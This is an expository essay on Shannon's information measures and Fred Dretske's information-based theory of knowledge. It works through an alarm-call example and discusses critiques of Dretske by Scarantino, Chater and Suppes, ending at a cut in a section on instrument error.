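# Information, knowledge and meaning: from Dretske's theory of information flow to thermodynamic definitions

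## Shannon's measures and what they leave out

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures how much one thing, such as a received telegram, reveals about another, such as the message somebody sent. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories founded it in 1948 to help engineers design telephone and telegraph systems. Tracks in snow, a fuel gauge and a spoken sentence all carry information in the everyday sense that somebody can learn something from them. Philosophers soon hoped that a precise theory of information could explain how parts of the physical world come to be about other parts, and how creatures come to know things, without assuming minds from the start. The philosopher Fred Dretske made the best-known attempt in 1981, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, where he defined knowledge as belief caused by information. Later philosophers relaxed his conditions,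 and some physicists have tried to define meaningful information as information that keeps a system in existence.

Shannon acknowledged that he had no theory of what messages are about, but nearly everyone in the later debate uses his quantities or reacts against them.

### The quantities

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, described a communication system as a chain. An information source selects a message from a set of possible messages. A transmitter turns the message into a signal, and a channel, such as a pair of wires or a beam of light, carries the signal to a receiver, which is meant to reconstruct the message. Noise may alter the signal on the way. Philosophers use the same scheme more loosely and apply it even where nobody has sent anything. They count as a source any part of the world that can be in one of several states, as a signal any event that may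 depend on that state, and as the channel whatever connects the two.

Alarm calls are a standard case. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, uses the calls that vervet monkeys give when an eagle is near, and a simplified version with invented numbers is enough to show every quantity at work. Suppose that an eagle is present with probability 0.1. A monkey gives the call with probability 0.9 if there is an eagle and with probability 0.05 if there is none. The source then has two states, eagle and no eagle, and the signal has two values, call and silence. (Silence counts, since a listener can learn from it.)

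The surprisal of a single outcome *s* is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, in bits:

h(s) = −log₂ p(s)

A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit. If an eagle has a 10% chance of appearing, its appearance has a surprisal of 3.32 bits and its absence only 0.15, because absence is more likely. Shannon chose a logarithmic measure for practical reasons. Two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one, but the number of possible patterns is squared when a second card is added. The logarithm of that number doubles.

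Shannon entropy is the average surprisal of the source, and so a measure of uncertainty about its state:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

For the eagle, the entropy is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.47 bits. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally probable. (In thermodynamics, the same formula gives the entropy of a physical system.) Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, no other formula meets three modest conditions. It must vary continuously with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely options, and give the same total when one choice is split into two successive ones. But he thought the real justification for the formula was what it lets engineers do. For example, a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 has an entropy of 1.75 bits. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 matches this with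 an average of 1.75 binary digits per letter, while a fixed-length code needs two.

Equivocation is the uncertainty about the source that remains once the signal has arrived, averaged over the possible signals *r*:

H(S|R) = −Σ p(r) Σ p(s|r) log₂ p(s|r)

Shannon motivated equivocation, the receiver's average remaining uncertainty about what was sent, with a line that carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and flips one in a hundred. The equivocation is 81 bits a second, so the line transmits information at 919 bits a second. Subtracting only the ten errors would give 990, which is too high because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. The same method would give 500 bits a second for a line whose output had nothing to do with its input, since half the digits would match by chance, though the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.

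What remains after the deduction is the mutual information, the average amount by which knowing the signal reduces uncertainty about the source:

I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R)

All of these except surprisal are averages over everything that might happen. For one particular signal and one particular state there is pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much that signal multiplies the probability of that state:

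i(s;r) = log₂ [p(s|r) / p(s)] = log₂ [p(s,r) / (p(s) p(r))] = log₂ [p(r|s) / p(r)]

Finn and Lizier (2018), in *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information*, trace pointwise mutual information to the early information theorists Woodward and Davies and Robert Fano, who called it "mutual information" and kept the word "average" for Shannon's version. The pointwise quantity is positive when the signal makes the state more probable, negative when it makes it less probable, and zero when the two are independent. Its average over all pairs of state and signal, weighted by how often each pair occurs, is Shannon's mutual information for the channel.

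### One alarm call in full

In a hypothetical 1,000 occasions, an eagle is present on 100, and the monkey calls on 90 of those and stays silent on 10. On the 900 occasions without an eagle, the monkey calls on 45 and stays silent on 855. Finn and Lizier recommend thinking of a signal as something that excludes possibilities. Here, a listener who hears the call can rule out the 865 silent occasions. That leaves 135, of which 90 have an eagle, so the probability of an eagle rises from 0.1 to 0.67. The pointwise mutual information of call and eagle is log₂(0.67/0.1), about 2.74 bits.

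The other three combinations follow in the same way.

| What happens | How often | Probability of that state, before and after the signal | Pointwise mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle, call | 0.090 | 0.10 → 0.67 | 2.74 bits |
| Eagle, silence | 0.010 | 0.10 → 0.01 | −3.11 bits |
| No eagle, call | 0.045 | 0.90 → 0.33 | −1.43 bits |
| No eagle, silence | 0.855 | 0.90 → 0.99 | 0.14 bits |

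The mutual information of the whole channel is the average of the figures in the last column, weighted by how often each combination occurs, and it comes to about 0.27 bits. The average is small because on most occasions there is no eagle, the monkey is silent, and the silence confirms what the listener already expected.

Entropies give the same answer. The listener's uncertainty is 0.47 bits before any signal, 0.09 bits after silence and 0.92 bits after a call. The average of the last two, weighted by how often each signal occurs, is an equivocation of 0.20 bits, and 0.47 − 0.20 is again 0.27. Although a call makes an eagle far more probable, it raises the listener's uncertainty from 0.47 to 0.92 bits.

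The listener's uncertainty does rise, because entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the states, regardless of which state has how much. Before the call the listener could be nine-tenths sure that the sky was clear. Afterwards the odds are two to one in favour of an eagle, which is closer to an even bet. Shannon's theorem that knowledge of one variable never increases uncertainty about another holds for the average over signals, but a single signal can increase it. *Inference*, a chapter of Paul Penfield's MIT course notes, has a similar medical example. Penfield assumes, for illustration, that a test for the gene behind Huntington's disease gives 2% false positives and 1% false negatives. About one person in 10,000 carries the gene, and for somebody with no family history a positive result raises the probability from 0.01% to 0.49%. The probability grows almost fiftyfold,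 and the patient's uncertainty grows about thirtyfold. For somebody with an affected parent, who starts at 50%, the same result leaves hardly any doubt. Averaged over both outcomes, the test supplies 0.89 bits to a person with the family history and 0.00055 bits to a person without it, so the amount of information depends on the starting probabilities as well as on the test.

The call carried 2.74 bits of information if we measure how far it supported the presence of an eagle, but −0.45 bits if we measure how much uncertainty it removed. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that such negative amounts contradict the naive notion of information content. *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* describes a third measure, which goes back to Fano and is never negative. It averages the pointwise values over the states, weighted by each state's probability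 after the call, and gives 1.35 bits. Its drawback is that it is not additive over successive observations. All three measures, properly averaged, give the same 0.27 bits for the channel. They differ only for single signals, which are what a theory of meaning or knowledge has to deal with.

### Why Shannon set meaning aside

Shannon granted at the outset that messages often have meaning, in the sense that they refer to things, but he wrote that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." His reason was that the builder of a telephone line does not know what people will say on it, so the line has to work for every message they might choose. The builder needs to know which messages are possible and how probable each one is.

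Shannon defined the capacity of a channel as the greatest mutual information it can achieve with any source. He proved that a suitable code can carry information at any rate up to that capacity with as few errors as one likes, and that no code can do so above it. The theorem can hold for both love letters and stock prices only because its quantities don't depend on what the messages are about.

Shannon's measures do not depend on what messages mean. Warren Weaver's *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), the best-known exposition of the theory, describes a sender who must choose between two messages, the whole text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". If the two are equally likely, the choice amounts to one bit, and a single relay, open or closed, can transmit it. Weaver concluded that information in this sense belongs to the situation as a whole,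 and concerns what one could say more than what one does say. Shannon's own paper gives the example of a machine that computes the successive digits of π. Its entropy is zero because nothing about its output is left to chance, so no channel is needed to transmit the digits. A person who wanted to know the hundredth digit would still learn something from the machine.

Weststeijn (2022), in *The Relation Between Shannon Information and Semantic Information*, illustrates the contrast with the sentence "The milk is in the fridge." A reader learns where the milk is, while an information theorist asks which source produced the sentence and how likely it was to do so, and answers with a number.

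Shannon's theory is still useful for studying meaning, and Weaver warned against concluding otherwise. A listener can use only the signals that get through, so any limit on accurate transmission also limits the communication of meaning. Shannon himself wrote in 1950 that no single concept of information was likely to serve every use people would have for it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) records.

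### Amounts and contents

Dretske thought the problem with Shannon's measures began with averaging. Suppose one message reports that someone's grandmother has had a stroke and another that their daughter is getting married. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) observed that we can average the amount of information the two messages carry but not what they say, because content belongs to particular signals. Entropy and mutual information are properties of a whole ensemble of possible messages, so nobody can recover the content of any one message from them.

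Mutual information does not distinguish an alarm from an all-clear. Suppose a second troop of monkeys calls when the sky is clear and falls silent when it sees an eagle, with the same error rates as the first troop. Its channel also carries 0.27 bits, but a newcomer who confused the two troops' calls would soon be killed by an eagle. *On the Symmetry of Evidential Support* (Molnar, 2026) makes the general point that mutual information measures the amount of dependence between two variables and not its direction.

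Pointwise mutual information does better because it concerns one signal and one state, and its sign distinguishes the alarm from the all-clear. It still falls short of content in at least two ways. First, it is symmetric. Molnar gives seven proofs that one event is evidence for another exactly when the second is evidence for the first, and the formula assigns the same 2.74 bits whether one starts from the eagle or the call. Yet if either is about the other, the call is about the eagle, not the reverse. Second, a signal raises the probability of many things at once. The alarm call makes an eagle more likely, but also a large bird, a shadow on the grass, a frightened monkey and danger to small animals, and each has its own positive value. Choosing the largest would not obviously help, since the monkey's fright may well be more closely associated with the call than the eagle is, and most people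 would still take the call to be about the eagle.

Dretske still considered Shannon's theory relevant. Shannon built his averages from conditional probabilities, which describe how strongly one condition depends on another, and Dretske thought this dependence is what allows a signal to inform anybody of anything.

### Two kinds of meaning

The philosopher Paul Grice had already distinguished two uses of "mean", and the difference between them shows how much remains to be explained. The examples in *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) are a patient's spots, which mean measles, and three rings on the bell of a bus, which mean that the bus is full. Nobody can say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles" without contradiction. If the patient does not have measles, the spots never meant measles. But someone can say that the three rings mean that the bus is full and add that the conductor has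 made a mistake. We can also infer from the rings, but not from the spots, that somebody meant something by them.

Grice called the meaning natural when spots mean measles, and nonnatural when three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full. He avoided "conventional", the word many people use for the second kind, because some gestures have nonnatural meaning without any convention behind them. On his account, to mean something nonnaturally by an utterance is to intend it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. Showing a man a photograph of his wife with a lover does not count, because the photograph would make him suspicious even if he found it by accident. Drawing him a picture of the scene does count, because the drawing will persuade him only if he sees that somebody is trying to tell him something.

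Shannon's quantities seem to belong with what philosophers call natural information, which is what one event indicates about another because of regularities in the world. Scarantino, who links the idea to Grice, counts the information in alarm calls as natural. But the monkey's call is hard to classify this way. A third of the calls in the example come when there is no eagle. By Grice's test, those calls did not naturally mean an eagle, although they sound the same as the others and stand in the same statistical relation to eagles. We would ordinarily call them false alarms, which implies that they had a content and that it was wrong. Being wrong is a mark of nonnatural meaning, but Grice thought nonnatural meaning requires layered intentions, and few people would credit a monkey with those.

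Correlations are everywhere, and most of those in nature have no one to interpret them. The call correlates with eagles, but also with shadows and with fright. The later accounts must explain what has to be added to a correlation for one thing to have another as its content, in a way that allows for error. They must also explain what more is needed for a creature that receives the signal to know that the eagle is there.

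## Dretske's definition of the information a signal carries

Dretske's way of getting from correlations to contents was to demand certainty. His definition, from *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, uses four letters: r is the signal, s is some item at the source, F is a property that s may have, and k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

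p(s is F | r, k) = 1 and p(s is F | k) < 1

In Dretske's example, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is some fuel left only if, given the reading, there is no chance that the tank is empty. The second half of the definition excludes whatever was certain beforehand. Chater's doctoral thesis on Dretske's theory, *Information and Information Processing* (1989), shows that without it, Johnny's forgetting his homework would carry the information that the sun will rise, because if the sun is certain to rise, it is certain to rise given anything at all.

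The monkey's alarm call fails Dretske's test. The probability of an eagle given a call is 0.67, so no call carries the information that an eagle is near, not even one given when an eagle is overhead. Silence fails too, although it makes it 99% probable that no eagle is near. Dretske allowed such signals a weaker content. Scarantino recalls Dretske's example of a source with four equally likely states and a signal that raises the probability of one of them to 0.8. Dretske thought the best we can say is that the signal carries the information that the source is *probably* in that state.

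Dretske's definition also implies that nobody can receive false information, a consequence that later philosophers dispute. He says false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck.

### From amounts to a content

Dretske reached the definition by way of Shannon's quantities. He took the surprisal of a state as the information that its occurrence generates. To find how much of that a particular signal carries, he subtracted the equivocation of that one signal:

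h(s) − H(S|r), where H(S|r) = −Σ p(s|r) log₂ p(s|r)

He then set three conditions for a signal r to carry the information that s is F. The signal must carry as much information about s as s's being F generates. s must be F. And the information the signal carries must be, or include, the information that s's being F generates, rather than an equal amount about something else. The first condition is why the probability that s is F, given the signal, must be 1. A signal that carries all the information about whether s is F has zero equivocation on that question, so it makes either F or its absence certain. Since s is F, the signal must make F certain.

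A story from the book, which Chater quotes, explains why the third condition is needed. Eight employees must choose one of themselves for an unpleasant task and send the name to their manager. Shirley is in delicate health, so they agree to write "Herman" if either Herman or Shirley is chosen. Herman is chosen. Choosing one person out of eight generates 3 bits, and the memo leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of equivocation, so it carries 2 bits. "Herman or Shirley was chosen" and "Herman or Donald was chosen" are both true and both have a surprisal of 2 bits, so the amount of information does not show which one the memo carries. The definition does, because given the memo, the probability of "Herman or Shirley" is 1 and that of "Herman or Donald" is only 0.5.

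Scarantino found a fault in Dretske's measure for single signals. Dretske objected to averages, but his equivocation for a single signal is still an average over all the states that the signal leaves open. For example, after an alarm call, the surprisal of an eagle is 0.58 bits and the surprisal of a clear sky is 1.58 bits. Dretske's formula subtracts their weighted average, 0.92 bits, from the eagle's original 3.32 bits, which gives 2.40 bits. Scarantino instead recommends pointwise mutual information, which subtracts only the eagle's own 0.58 bits and gives 2.74 bits.

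The gap can be much larger than this. If an eagle is present but the monkey misses it and stays silent, the listener is left with only 0.09 bits of uncertainty. By Dretske's formula, the silence then carries 3.23 bits about the eagle, more than the call does. The pointwise value is −3.11 bits, which is correctly negative because the silence is misleading.

None of this damages the definition itself, because when a signal makes a state certain, its equivocation is zero and both formulas reduce to the surprisal of that state. The fault does matter if we also want to use Dretske's formula to measure the information that uncertain signals carry. It is also consistent with the views of Scarantino, who calls the role of Shannon's theory in the definition modest, and Chater, who thinks the theory adds little once we have the essence of the account. The definition needs only the conditional probability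 and the idea of a channel without equivocation.

Dretske meant the definition to cover only what a signal indicates *about* a given item, not which item it is. Chater finds this too narrow. Suppose I hear snoring next door and know that one of the two dogs is asleep. If somebody looks in and whispers "Fido", I learn which dog it is but nothing new about what the dog is doing. The memo about Herman seems to be another such case. Chater's remedy is to let any proposition replace "s is F", which requires no other change to the definition.

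### Why the probability must be 1

Dretske gave three arguments for the strict requirement that the probability be 1. One concerns conjunctions. Suppose that any probability above 0.9 were enough. A signal that gave a probability of 0.91 to s's being F and 0.91 to its being G would then carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G. But if the 9% of cases in which s is not F are different from the 9% in which it is not G, then s is both F and G in only 82% of cases, so the signal would not carry the information that s is F and G.

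A higher threshold doesn't help, as Chater shows with scratch cards. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and one card in a thousand wins. For any one of twenty cards, the buyer has the information that it will lose (probability 0.999), but the buyer lacks the information that all twenty will lose (0.98). Worse, scratching a losing card gives the buyer no new information, though nobody would throw the cards away unscratched. Chater mentions that we could choose a new threshold for each situation, but then we would have to analyse the situation before we could say what information anything in it carries.

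Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary that appeared with Dretske's summary of the book, did not see this as an objection. Probabilities behave this way, he argued, and so do sensible people, who often doubt a conclusion more when it rests on more separate pieces of evidence.

Dretske's next argument relies on his xerox principle, the rule that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A perfect photocopy of a perfect photocopy loses nothing of the original. When every link is certain, the principle holds, since if C never occurs without B, and B never occurs without A, then C never occurs without A. But if the probability at each link is 0.91, the probability of A given C may be only about 0.83. A signal that needs only a probability of 0.9 to carry information can therefore violate the principle,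 because both links meet the threshold but the chain from C to A does not.

Chater illustrates this with a row of dominoes. If each domino has a 99% chance of knocking over the next, the chance that the last one falls is one in a million after about 1,375 links. If a probability of 0.99 were enough to carry information, then on the rare occasions when all the dominoes fell, the xerox principle would still imply that the fall of the first carried the information that the last would fall.

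Suppes replied that information decays, and that this is "exactly what we expect in the real world." People make mistakes when they pass things on, and others allow for it. Shannon's mathematics seems to support Suppes. Shannon's noisy telephone line transmits 919 bits out of every 1,000. If an engineer connects its output to a second line of the same kind, about 860 get through, and each further line reduces the number again. This loss is not paradoxical, and Shannon's theory measures it exactly.

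Dretske could accept all of that about amounts of information and still insist on the xerox principle for contents. Chater compares giving up the principle to giving up chains of inference in logic, where a proof of B from C and a proof of A from B make a proof of A from C. So the disagreement is about whether carrying information is like proving something, which either happens or doesn't, or like giving evidence, which comes in degrees. The conjunction argument and the xerox principle are both hard to resist on the first view but have little force on the second.

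Dretske's remaining argument is meant to show why we should prefer the all-or-nothing notion. Suppose somebody draws a ball at random from a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones. Dretske thought that you clearly cannot know the ball is red just from knowing which bag it came from, and asked why we should then suppose that you have the information that it is red. The same would go for a bag with 99 or 999 red balls and a single white one, so any probability threshold below 1 would be arbitrary and would separate information from knowledge.

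The intuition about the bag is strong, but it may arise because the draw does not depend on the ball's colour, rather than because of the 6% chance that the ball is white. In a second case, the bag holds equal numbers of red and white balls, and a witness who names colours correctly 94% of the time looks at the drawn ball and says "red". The probability of red is again 0.94, but many people would be willing to say that they had learned the colour. Dretske's definition treats both cases alike, so he would have to explain away the difference.

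The argument also works only if information has to yield knowledge. Suppes pointed out that we often use the word "information" even when it doesn't. For example, when a lawyer is on holiday, the office may have information about the travel plans from which a client can conclude that the lawyer is almost certainly on the East Coast. It is natural to call this information even though nobody knows where the lawyer is.

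Dretske saw only one reason to require a probability of less than 1, the sceptical worry that few signals, if any, ever reach 1. He answered that we calculate such probabilities while holding fixed certain circumstances, which he called channel conditions.

### Nested information

A signal that makes one thing certain also makes many others certain. If it carries the information that s is a square, it also carries the information that s is a rectangle, that s is a parallelogram, that s is not a circle, and that s is either a circle or a square. Dretske called these further pieces of information nested in the first. In general, the information that t is G is nested in s's being F when s's being F carries the information that t is G. The connection need not be logical. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that somebody is pressing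 the button, then by the xerox principle the sound also carries the information that somebody is pressing the button.

A signal therefore has no single informational content, which distinguishes information from linguistic meaning. In another of Dretske's examples, Herman says that he won't come to a party. His words mean only that he won't come, but they may also carry the information that he dislikes the host and that he speaks English.

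Dretske's definition partly removes the symmetry that kept pointwise mutual information from amounting to content. A signal can guarantee a state that does not guarantee the signal. For example, a certain light can come only from a star with a certain composition, but dust may hide such a star. The symmetry returns when the signal and the state guarantee each other. Chater describes an observer who shouts "Hurrah!" when, and only when, a coin lands heads. The shout carries the information that the coin landed heads, and the coin's landing heads equally carries the information that the observer shouts. Nesting does not resolve the other difficulty, that one signal favours many states at once.

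### Lawful dependence and a trace of aboutness

Dretske held that a signal can match a fact perfectly without carrying information about it. Suppose two rooms are both at 72°F, and a thermometer in one of them reads 72. It carries the information that its own room is at 72°F, but not that the other room is. Had its own room been colder, the thermometer would not have read 72, whereas the other room could have been at any temperature. *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a blog post, gives a similar example. A clock stops at 6:30 in the evening, and somebody happens to look at it at that time the next day. The clock is right, but if all the minutes of the day are equally likely, the probability that it is 6:30 p.m. given what the clock shows is 1 in 1,440.

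Dretske applied the same reasoning to lasting coincidences. Suppose that whenever C dials D's number, A happens to be dialling B's. If this is pure coincidence, the ringing of D's phone carries no information about A, because a coincidence doesn't change the conditional probability however often it recurs. So the probabilities Dretske had in mind can't simply be the proportion of past cases in which two things occurred together, since that proportion would be 100% here.

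It is harder to say what the probabilities are. According to the same blog post, Dretske preferred an objective interpretation but thought the formalism would work with a subjective one. In *Evolution and information*, Stegmann reports problems with both. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, we cannot use information to explain what belief is. If they are propensities, meaning tendencies of one state to bring about another, the definition often requires a propensity in the wrong direction. For example, it uses the probability of an eagle given an alarm call, but alarm calls have no tendency to bring about eagles.

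Because Dretske requires lawful dependence, information shares one feature of intentionality up to a point, a consequence he valued highly. Intentionality is philosophers' term for the way mental states are about things. One symptom of it is that swapping two descriptions of the same thing can turn a true report of a belief into a false one. Somebody may believe that a certain man is my cousin without believing that he is Susan's husband, even if my cousin is Susan's husband. Similarly, if every sphere in the neighbourhood is plastic by pure accident, a state in somebody's brain may depend on a thing's being spherical without depending on its being plastic. The state then carries the information that the thing is spherical but not that it is plastic.

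Dretske called this the first order of intentionality, and he was happy to find it in voltmeters and thermometers because it meant that purely physical relations contain a trace of the mental. It is only a trace, because a signal that carries a piece of information also carries whatever follows from it by law. Water always contains oxygen, so any signal that carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen. A child, however, can believe that there is water in a glass without having any beliefs about oxygen.

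### What the receiver already knows

Dretske included k in the definition because of cases like this one, which Chater quotes from the book. There is a peanut under one of four shells. Before you arrive, I turn over shells 1 and 2 and find them empty, but I don't tell you. We then turn over shell 3 together and both see that it is empty too. For me this reduces two possibilities to one, which is 1 bit, and I now have the information that the peanut is under shell 4. You don't have that information, because for you the same observation reduces four possibilities to three, which is 0.42 bits.

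Dretske defined knowledge in terms of information, so if the information a signal carries depends on what the receiver knows, the two definitions seem circular. Dretske answered that k is "dischargeable by recursive applications of the definition", meaning that we can replace each piece of prior knowledge with the earlier signal that supplied it. This works well for the first steps of the shell game. I know that shell 2 is empty because I looked under it, and what I saw carried that information whether or not I had looked under shell 1. But I also need to know that there is exactly one peanut and that it is under one of these four shells. Perhaps I learned this by watching somebody set up the game, but what I learned from watching may have depended on knowing still other things.

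Dretske claimed that we eventually reach information that does not depend on any prior knowledge about the source. Scarantino, who quotes this claim, knows of no one who has spelled out the details. The gap seems serious to me only for the last step, but escaping the circle depends on that step.

Some have tried to do without k. The blog post suggests treating the lifting of all the shells as one long signal, which carries the information about shell 4 for anyone who receives the whole of it. Chater would move the receiver's knowledge out of the definition and into the choice of a model. We describe my situation with a source that has two possible states and yours with a source that has four, and the definition then applies to each without mentioning anybody's knowledge. But a signal then carries information only relative to a model, and Chater argues that there is no single correct model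 of the world.

How much k makes information less objective is disputed. Stegmann notes that k undermines the picture of information as existing in the world independently of observers. Dretske replied, in a later passage that Scarantino quotes, that something can be relative without being subjective. People weigh less on the moon than on Earth, but their weight is still objective. This seems right, because once we fix what somebody knows, the information the empty shell adds is a matter of fact. But the reply doesn't remove the circularity, since an objective definition can still use the notion it was supposed to explain.

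### The lawful version

Late in the book, Dretske explained a conditional probability of 1 as meaning that a lawful regularity rules out the signal's occurring when s is not F. He presented this as an interpretation of his definition, but Scarantino argues that it is a second definition because it omits k. The two formulations give different results in several of the cases above if "lawful" means guaranteed by a law of nature or of logic.

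| Case | Probability of 1, given r and k | Guarantee by a law |
|---|---|---|
| Light that only stars of one composition emit | Carries the information about the composition | Carries it |
| Shell 3 is empty, for the player who has seen shells 1 and 2 | Carries the information that the peanut is under shell 4 | Does not, since no law keeps peanuts away from shells 1 and 2 |
| The memo with Herman's name | Carries the information that Herman or Shirley was chosen | Does not, since the employees' agreement is not a law |
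| Any signal at all, and the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 | Does not carry it, since it was certain already | Carries it |

The lawful version escapes the circle, so it is at least a candidate for explaining knowledge. But it is even more demanding than the probabilistic one, and it fails to cover two of Dretske's own examples. Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin later proposed a version that keeps only the dependence. As Stegmann explains it, a doorbell carries the information that somebody is at the door if it would not have rung with nobody there, whether or not any law is involved. Their account excludes arithmetic by a special clause and needs no k. But it still gets the shell game wrong, because if the peanut were not under shell 4, it might have been under shell 1 or 2, and shell 3 would still have been empty.

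Some still defend the lawful view, including Baker (2021) in *Natural Information, Factivity and Nomicity*. But Scarantino reports that by 1988 Dretske no longer required a law, only some condition, "lawful or otherwise", that explains why the correlation persists. An agreement among Shirley's colleagues to protect her would presumably be enough, for as long as they kept to it.

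## Knowledge as belief caused by information

Dretske needed a definition of information chiefly in order to define knowledge. He proposed that somebody knows that s is F if and only if they believe it and the information that s is F causes or sustains the belief. ("Sustains" is there for people who held the belief already. If you guess that there is wine left and then see the bottle, your guess becomes knowledge once the sight of the wine is what keeps you believing it.)

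Dretske restricted the analysis to perceptual knowledge of contingent facts about the thing perceived, such as seeing that this is blue, or moving, or a dog, so it does not cover arithmetic. For perceptual knowledge, he hoped to do without justification, reasons and evidence, the notions philosophers usually rely on. Someone looking at a half-full bottle in good light needs no argument to know that there is wine in it. Dretske also wanted to leave open the possibility that a frog or a dog can know things without being able to weigh evidence.

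The analysis readily attributes knowledge to frogs, but less readily to vervet monkeys. A monkey that hears the alarm call and comes to believe that an eagle is near does not know it, even if the eagle is there, because a third of such calls are false alarms. To know, the monkey has to look up and see the eagle.

### How information can cause a belief

Information is abstract, and it is not obvious how it could cause anything. Dretske's answer is that information causes a belief if the properties of the signal that carry the information are the ones that produce the belief. In his example, you and a friend have agreed on a coded knock of three quick knocks, a pause, and three more. The pattern carries the information that your friend has arrived, while the pitch and loudness of the knocks do not. If the pattern convinces you that your friend is there, the information has caused your belief.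 The knocks may also frighten a fly and rattle the windows, but the information did not cause those effects, because any knocks that loud would have had them.

Two people can therefore hear the same knocks and form the same true belief, although only one of them knows that the friend is at the door. Suppose a second listener is so eager for the friend to come that any knock would have convinced them. If a stranger might have knocked instead, the eager listener has a true belief but no knowledge.

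Dretske granted that the temporal pattern is a genuine physical cause, but he thought we need to mention information when many different signals have the same effect. For example, a driver stops because he can see that he is nearly out of petrol. He could have seen this from many angles and in many kinds of light, and the resulting patterns of stimulation in his eyes may have nothing in common except the information they carry.

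Whether a belief is knowledge depends on how that particular belief came about, not on whether the believer is reliable in general. A gullible man will believe you if you tell him there are three elephants in your backyard, so his believing it is no sign that there are any. But if he looks out and sees three elephants, he knows they are there.

The causal condition needs at least one qualification. Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, mentions an objection by Alvin Plantinga, in which a signal sets off a neurological instrument that produces the right belief by stimulating the brain directly, and few would call that belief knowledge. Jäger adds that the causal chain must not be deviant, but admits that philosophers have found it difficult to say which chains are deviant.

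### Gettier, the twins and the lottery

Many philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples. Simon D'Alfonso's blog post *Dretske's Account of Knowledge Against Some Epistemological Cases* retells one of them. Smith has strong evidence that his friend Jones owns a Ford. He doesn't know where another friend, Brown, is, but he picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is therefore true and justified, but it isn't knowledge.

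Such cases arise because one can be justified in believing something false and then validly infer something true from it. Dretske's analysis prevents this at the first step, since nobody can have the information that Jones owns a Ford if he doesn't. And nothing Smith has seen makes it certain that Brown is in Barcelona. (Smith's belief is an inference, so it lies outside the analysis as Dretske restricted it, but the diagnosis carries over.)

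Dretske's example of the twins illustrates the requirement of certainty. You see Jimmy come through the door and believe that it is Jimmy. But he has a twin, Johnny, who looks just like him. Johnny rarely comes home this early, so you are very probably right. Dretske held that you still don't know that it is Jimmy as long as Johnny remains a relevant possibility, because you would have seen the same thing if it had been Johnny.

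Dretske treated lotteries the same way. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each of the 999,999 losers could believe, correctly and with excellent reason, that their ticket will lose. Yet none of them seems to know this before the draw. Theories on which a high enough probability gives knowledge have trouble explaining why. On Dretske's theory, the equivocation about any one ticket is only roughly 0.00002 bits, but it isn't zero, so the holder lacks the information needed to know that the ticket will lose.

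The lottery example is harder for Dretske to explain after the draw. Most people would say that you can learn from a newspaper that your ticket has lost, although newspapers presumably misprint numbers more often than once in a million. If a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong prevents knowledge before the draw, Dretske has to explain why a larger chance doesn't prevent it afterwards.

### Being right by luck

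Some Gettier-style cases seem to survive the analysis. In one, a machine has a red light that comes on when, and only when, the machine is too hot. A visitor sees the light, does not know what it is for, and asks a companion who is usually reliable. The companion does not know either but confidently says that the machine is overheating, and the visitor believes it. In another, eight employees again choose one of themselves and tell their manager who it is, this time by the colour of an envelope. Pink stands for Herman. The manager does not know the code but believes that Herman was chosen because pink is the colour of his ties.

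In both cases the belief is true, the signal guarantees its truth, and the property that carries the information (the light being on or the envelope being pink) helps cause the belief. Dretske's analysis therefore implies that the visitor and the manager have knowledge, but intuitively they have made lucky guesses.

Defenders reply that the information a signal carries depends on k, what the receiver already knows. They say that because the visitor doesn't know what the light means, the light doesn't make overheating certain *for the visitor*. This reply doesn't work if the probabilities are objective, as Dretske preferred. If the light never comes on unless the machine is too hot, then the probability that it is too hot, given the light, is 1, whatever the visitor knows. The reply would work if the probabilities measured what the visitor has reason to expect, but then "reason to expect"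 would play much of the role that justification played in the older theories.

William Edward Morris (1990), in *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information*, argued for a general version of this conclusion. Morris found the information-theoretic framework attractive but inadequate as an account of knowledge, and saw no way to tighten it without a theory of justification, which Dretske had meant to avoid.

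It may be enough to require, instead of justification, that the believer can tell the relevant signals apart and respond to each correctly. The manager, who can't read the code, would fail this test, since an envelope in Donald's colour would have suggested nothing, or the wrong person. Frogs could meet this condition. But it would bring back the general reliability that Dretske deliberately left out when he allowed the gullible man to know about the elephants. It would therefore have to be limited to reliability with signals of a particular kind, and someone would have to specify how broad those kinds are.

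### The voltmeter's spring

Even where the analysis gives the right answer, it may do so only because it implies that hardly anyone knows anything. It requires a probability of 1, and real instruments and sense organs make mistakes. Suppes gave the example of a Geiger counter, whose click is supposed to carry the information that a radioactive atom has emitted an alpha particle. No counter in a complicated experiment is perfectly efficient, so physicists expect some false alarms and some misses. They have also routinely reported measurements with a standard error since the middle of the nineteenth century. Dretske had written that an attendant who reads the gauge on a boiler knows what the pressure is. Suppes replied that the attendant could know at most what the gauge reads, and was sceptical even about that.

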